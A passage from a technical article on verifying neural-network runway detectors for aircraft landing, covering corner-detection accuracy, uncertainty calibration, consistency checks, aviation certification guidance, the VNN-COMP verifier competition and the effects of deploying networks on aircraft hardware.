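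Luo and Liu's joint check doesn't apply to this detector, because it covers only software that takes the highest-scoring cell. But a verifier can avoid the division in the softmax. Multiplying both sides by the sum of exponentials, which is always positive, turns the condition x ≤ b into

Σⱼ exp(hⱼ) · (j/6 − b) ≤ 0

A standard ResNet-18 usually produces 7 × 7 heatmaps from a crop this large. With four heatmaps of that size, such conditions involve only 196 scores, compared with 94,208 for the parked airplane.

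The team tested two versions of each of three standard networks, one with the soft-argmax and one with an ordinary fully connected output layer. The table shows the average corner error in pixels.

| Network | Fully connected | Soft-argmax |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1.46 | 0.80 |
| ResNet-50 | 2.50 | 0.65 |
| EfficientNet B5 | 10.59 | 0.50 |

All the models run at 30 to 60 images a second on a consumer laptop. Valentin and colleagues don't report pose errors in metres, and the scale of their pixels varies. When a runway is too large for the crop, the software halves the image's resolution until the runway fits, so one pixel of the crop may cover several pixels of the original photograph.

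They describe a random split of the images into training and validation sets. With such a split, the same runway can appear in both sets, and Daedalean's experience suggests that errors could be much larger on a runway not in the training set. They say that real-world images need further study.

For each corner coordinate, the network also predicts a standard deviation σ. Training minimises a loss that depends on the actual error r:

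r² / (2σ²) + log σ

The first term grows when σ is too small and the second grows when it is too large, so the average loss is lowest when σ matches the typical error. The published formula has log σ² in place of log σ, which would make the best σ about 30% too small. This may be a misprint, but the team did find the predictions slightly overconfident and suggests increasing each σ by about 20% for safety-critical use.

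Predictions are calibrated if, for example, 80% of the true positions fall within the predicted 80% ranges. A detector could achieve this while always predicting a large uncertainty, so Valentin and colleagues also check that the ranges are narrow. The typical σ is about 1 pixel.

### Checking the corners against each other

A network can report high confidence in a wrong answer on an unfamiliar image, so the system also checks whether the four detected corners are consistent with a single camera pose. The test comes from satellite navigation, where a receiver with more satellites than it needs can detect a faulty signal. The software computes the best-fitting pose, projects the known runway corners back into the image and measures how far they land from the detected ones. It then divides each difference by its σ and sums the squares.

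For example, suppose three points lie 10 m apart on a line that squarely faces a camera 100 m away. With a focal length of 250 pixels, they should appear at -25, 0 and 25 pixels. Suppose also that σ is 1 pixel for each point and the detector places the right-hand point at 31 instead of 25. The best fit places the points at -26, 2 and 30. The detected positions differ from the fit by 1, -2 and 1 pixels, so the statistic is 1 + 4 + 1 = 6.

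A value above 6 would occur by chance in about 1.4% of images if the uncertainties were correct. A test with a 1% false-alarm rate would therefore accept these points, although one is off by six standard deviations and the estimated distance has fallen from 100 m to 89 m. The test misses the error because the fitted pose has shifted to accommodate most of it.

Four corners have eight coordinates and a pose has six numbers, so the corners can be inconsistent with each other in only two independent ways. In the linear estimate, errors in the other six directions change the pose, and the test cannot detect them. More keypoints would help, and Boeing's 16 would allow 26 independent inconsistencies. Daedalean's extractor allows none, because any error in its six numbers gives a different pose.

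If the errors follow the predicted Gaussian distributions, the statistic for four corners exceeds s with probability e^(−s/2). A false-alarm rate of 1% therefore needs a threshold of 9.2. (The published algorithm rejects an image when the probability *density* is above a threshold, which would reject good fits and accept bad ones. It probably should use the cumulative probability.)

Valentin and colleagues found that the statistic closely followed the expected distribution on their validation images. When they shifted the corners at the far end of the runway by 184 m, the results were clearly separate from the normal ones, so the test can catch a large, inconsistent error. They don't report the false-alarm rate at any threshold or the smallest shift the test can detect.

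The false-alarm rate would have to be very low. At 30 images a second, a one-minute approach has 1,800 images. To keep the chance of any false alarm during the approach at 1%, assuming independent errors, the rate per image must be below about 6 in a million, which raises the threshold to about 24. The 1,261 validation images are too few to show whether the Gaussian model holds that far from its centre. A higher threshold also lets larger real errors go undetected.

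A worst-case proof would complement this test well because it would cover errors that move all four corners consistently, like any other error, while the outlier test can't detect them. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that their test gets weaker as the corner errors become more correlated and fails completely when the correlation is perfect.

### What aviation authorities ask for

EASA published its first guidance on machine learning in April 2021, for systems that assist a human. According to Balduzzi and colleagues, applicants could use it to prepare for approval before formal rules and accepted ways of meeting them were available. Valentin and colleagues cite a 2024 EASA concept paper that extends the guidance to level 2, where the system can act but a human can override it.

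Developers following the learning-assurance process study the trained network's robustness, then repeat the study on the version installed in the aircraft. Balduzzi and colleagues' summary doesn't name a required method or perturbation size, so a formal proof could support this step, but the main performance guarantee remains statistical.

For conventional avionics software, DO-333, a supplement to the DO-178C standard, already explains how applicants can use formal proofs as evidence. Those proofs usually show that code meets its written requirements. Requirements are much harder to write for a neural network, because nobody has precisely defined which images show a runway.

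A joint committee of more than 500 members from the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE reviewed the existing standards for machine learning and published a statement of concerns in April 2021. It expected to publish a process standard by the end of 2022. In July 2026, Paul, Prince and colleagues still wrote in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* that existing standards and guidelines may not be adequate for systems that use machine learning.

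GE researchers tried a different approach, called Overarching Properties, in a study for the FAA. An applicant argues that the specification captures what people need (intent), that the product meets the specification (correctness) and that anything else the product does is harmless (innocuity). The FAA and NASA are considering these properties as a basis for approving software that existing standards can't cover. Like the Daedalean study, the GE study doesn't represent FAA policy.

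The test case is a hypothetical system that uses three cameras to keep an aircraft on the runway's centre line after touchdown. Paul and colleagues assign it assurance level A, the strictest, which is for software whose failure could be catastrophic. They argue that developers have to connect a network's robustness, accuracy and training data to hazards for the whole aircraft, because analysing the network in isolation isn't enough. A robustness proof could support the correctness argument only if someone first showed that the perturbation set and the pose tolerance matched those hazards.

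### Verifiers in competition

VNN-COMP is an annual competition that compares neural network verifiers on common problems and equally priced hardware. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest with 25 benchmarks and seven ranked tools. α,β-CROWN came first, NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third. α,β-CROWN builds on the CROWN method used in abstract rendering.

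The competition's format can express combinations of "and" and "or" conditions on a network's inputs and outputs, which is enough to specify a pose tolerance, at least with the linear approximation of PnP. If the network outputs the corner coordinates directly, as Valentin and colleagues' network does, one more linear layer can convert them into six pose errors.

One benchmark is named after VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, more than ten times as many as the ResNet-18 airplane detector. But network size alone is a poor guide to how hard verification will be. In the Boeing study, Venus could prove results for noise in small patches around the keypoints but not for weaker noise over the whole image.

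The time limits for all the problems in a benchmark may total at most six hours. Luo and Liu's joint check averaged 231 seconds per image with four objects on the airplane, so at that rate it could check about 93 images in six hours. With Boeing's limit of three hours per problem, a benchmark could contain only two problems.

A correct answer adds 10 points and a wrong one subtracts 150, so a false proof cancels 15 correct results. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. If tools give different answers, the one that reports a violation has to supply a working counterexample. A false proof can go unnoticed if no tool finds a counterexample.

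### The network on the aircraft

Some counterexamples in the 2025 VNN-COMP competition worked on one computer but not on another. The organisers therefore published two sets of results, one with no tolerance for numerical differences and one with a small tolerance, and fifth and sixth place were swapped between them. Such numerical differences can also invalidate a proof whose margin is smaller than the rounding error on the aircraft's processor.

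Moving a network to an aircraft usually changes much more than the rounding. According to Balduzzi and colleagues, developers may merge operations, remove weights or quantise the network (store its numbers with fewer bits). They may also replace the graphics card with a specialised chip.

Suppose a neuron adds 576 inputs, all equal to 1, with weights between -1 and 1. Storing each weight in 8 bits changes it by at most about 0.004. If the errors are random, the sum typically changes by about 0.05, but it can change by up to about 2.3. A proof about the original network would need a large margin to cover this worst case in every layer, so it is usually better to verify the quantised network itself.

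Balduzzi and colleagues name ONNX as a format for moving a trained network to its final hardware, and the competition's tools also read ONNX. A team can therefore verify the exported network as well as the version it trained, but it still needs separate evidence about the chip's arithmetic.

The steps before the network can matter as much. The input to Daedalean's extractor is a crop chosen by another network. If the runway's bounding box is 100 pixels wide, the crop is 300 pixels wide, and each of its 128 columns covers about 2.3 camera pixels. Moving the box by 3 pixels shifts the whole runway by more than one pixel in the crop. Like a small camera movement, this shift can put the image far outside a perturbation set that models slight noise. A proof for the complete system would have to cover the possible positions and sizes of the crop.

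Verification is also far too slow to run on every image in flight. Daedalean's camera takes a new image every 167 milliseconds, and the sample requirements for its extractor allow less than 5 milliseconds for one run of the network. At the loosest tolerance, Luo and Liu's joint check took about 12 seconds for one object beside the airplane, during which the camera would take about 72 images.

Speed is less of an obstacle before deployment. At 12 seconds per image, proofs for 200,000 recorded images would take about 28 days on one server, and a team could divide the work among many servers. Larger networks or image changes that are harder to verify would take longer. The ResNet-18 airplane detector, for example, needed 5 to 26 minutes per image.

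### Finding a property worth proving

In *Is Neural Network Verification Useful and What Is Next?*, Johnson (2025), one of the competition's organisers and a developer of the verifier NNV, asks whether the field's progress has been useful so far. He acknowledges that over the past decade verification has extended to larger networks and more kinds of tasks, and has produced important case studies.

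The value of a proof about a landing system depends largely on which property developers choose to verify. For example, a proof that a keypoint doesn't move under invisible image noise would add little to Daedalean's safety argument. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) argues that developers must specify properties whether they write a program by hand or train it on data.

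Daedalean requires the extractor to work on images with a brightness between 30 and 140, presumably on the usual scale from 0 to 255, which suggests a better property to verify. A verifier could vary a recorded crop's brightness over that range and try to prove that all six outputs stay within set limits of their labelled values. That needs only 12 inequalities, compared with about 200,000 for Boeing's heatmaps. Because the pose formula is conventional software, reachability analysis could then convert the limits into metres and degrees, as Ladner and colleagues do for the camera equations.

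Such a proof looks feasible, though not easy. Each copy of the extractor has about as many parameters as Boeing's network, which Venus proved robust to brightness changes of up to about 13 grey levels either way on 16 of 20 images. Daedalean's required range is about four times as wide. A verifier would probably have to split that range into pieces, but because only brightness varies, the number of pieces grows only in proportion to the range.
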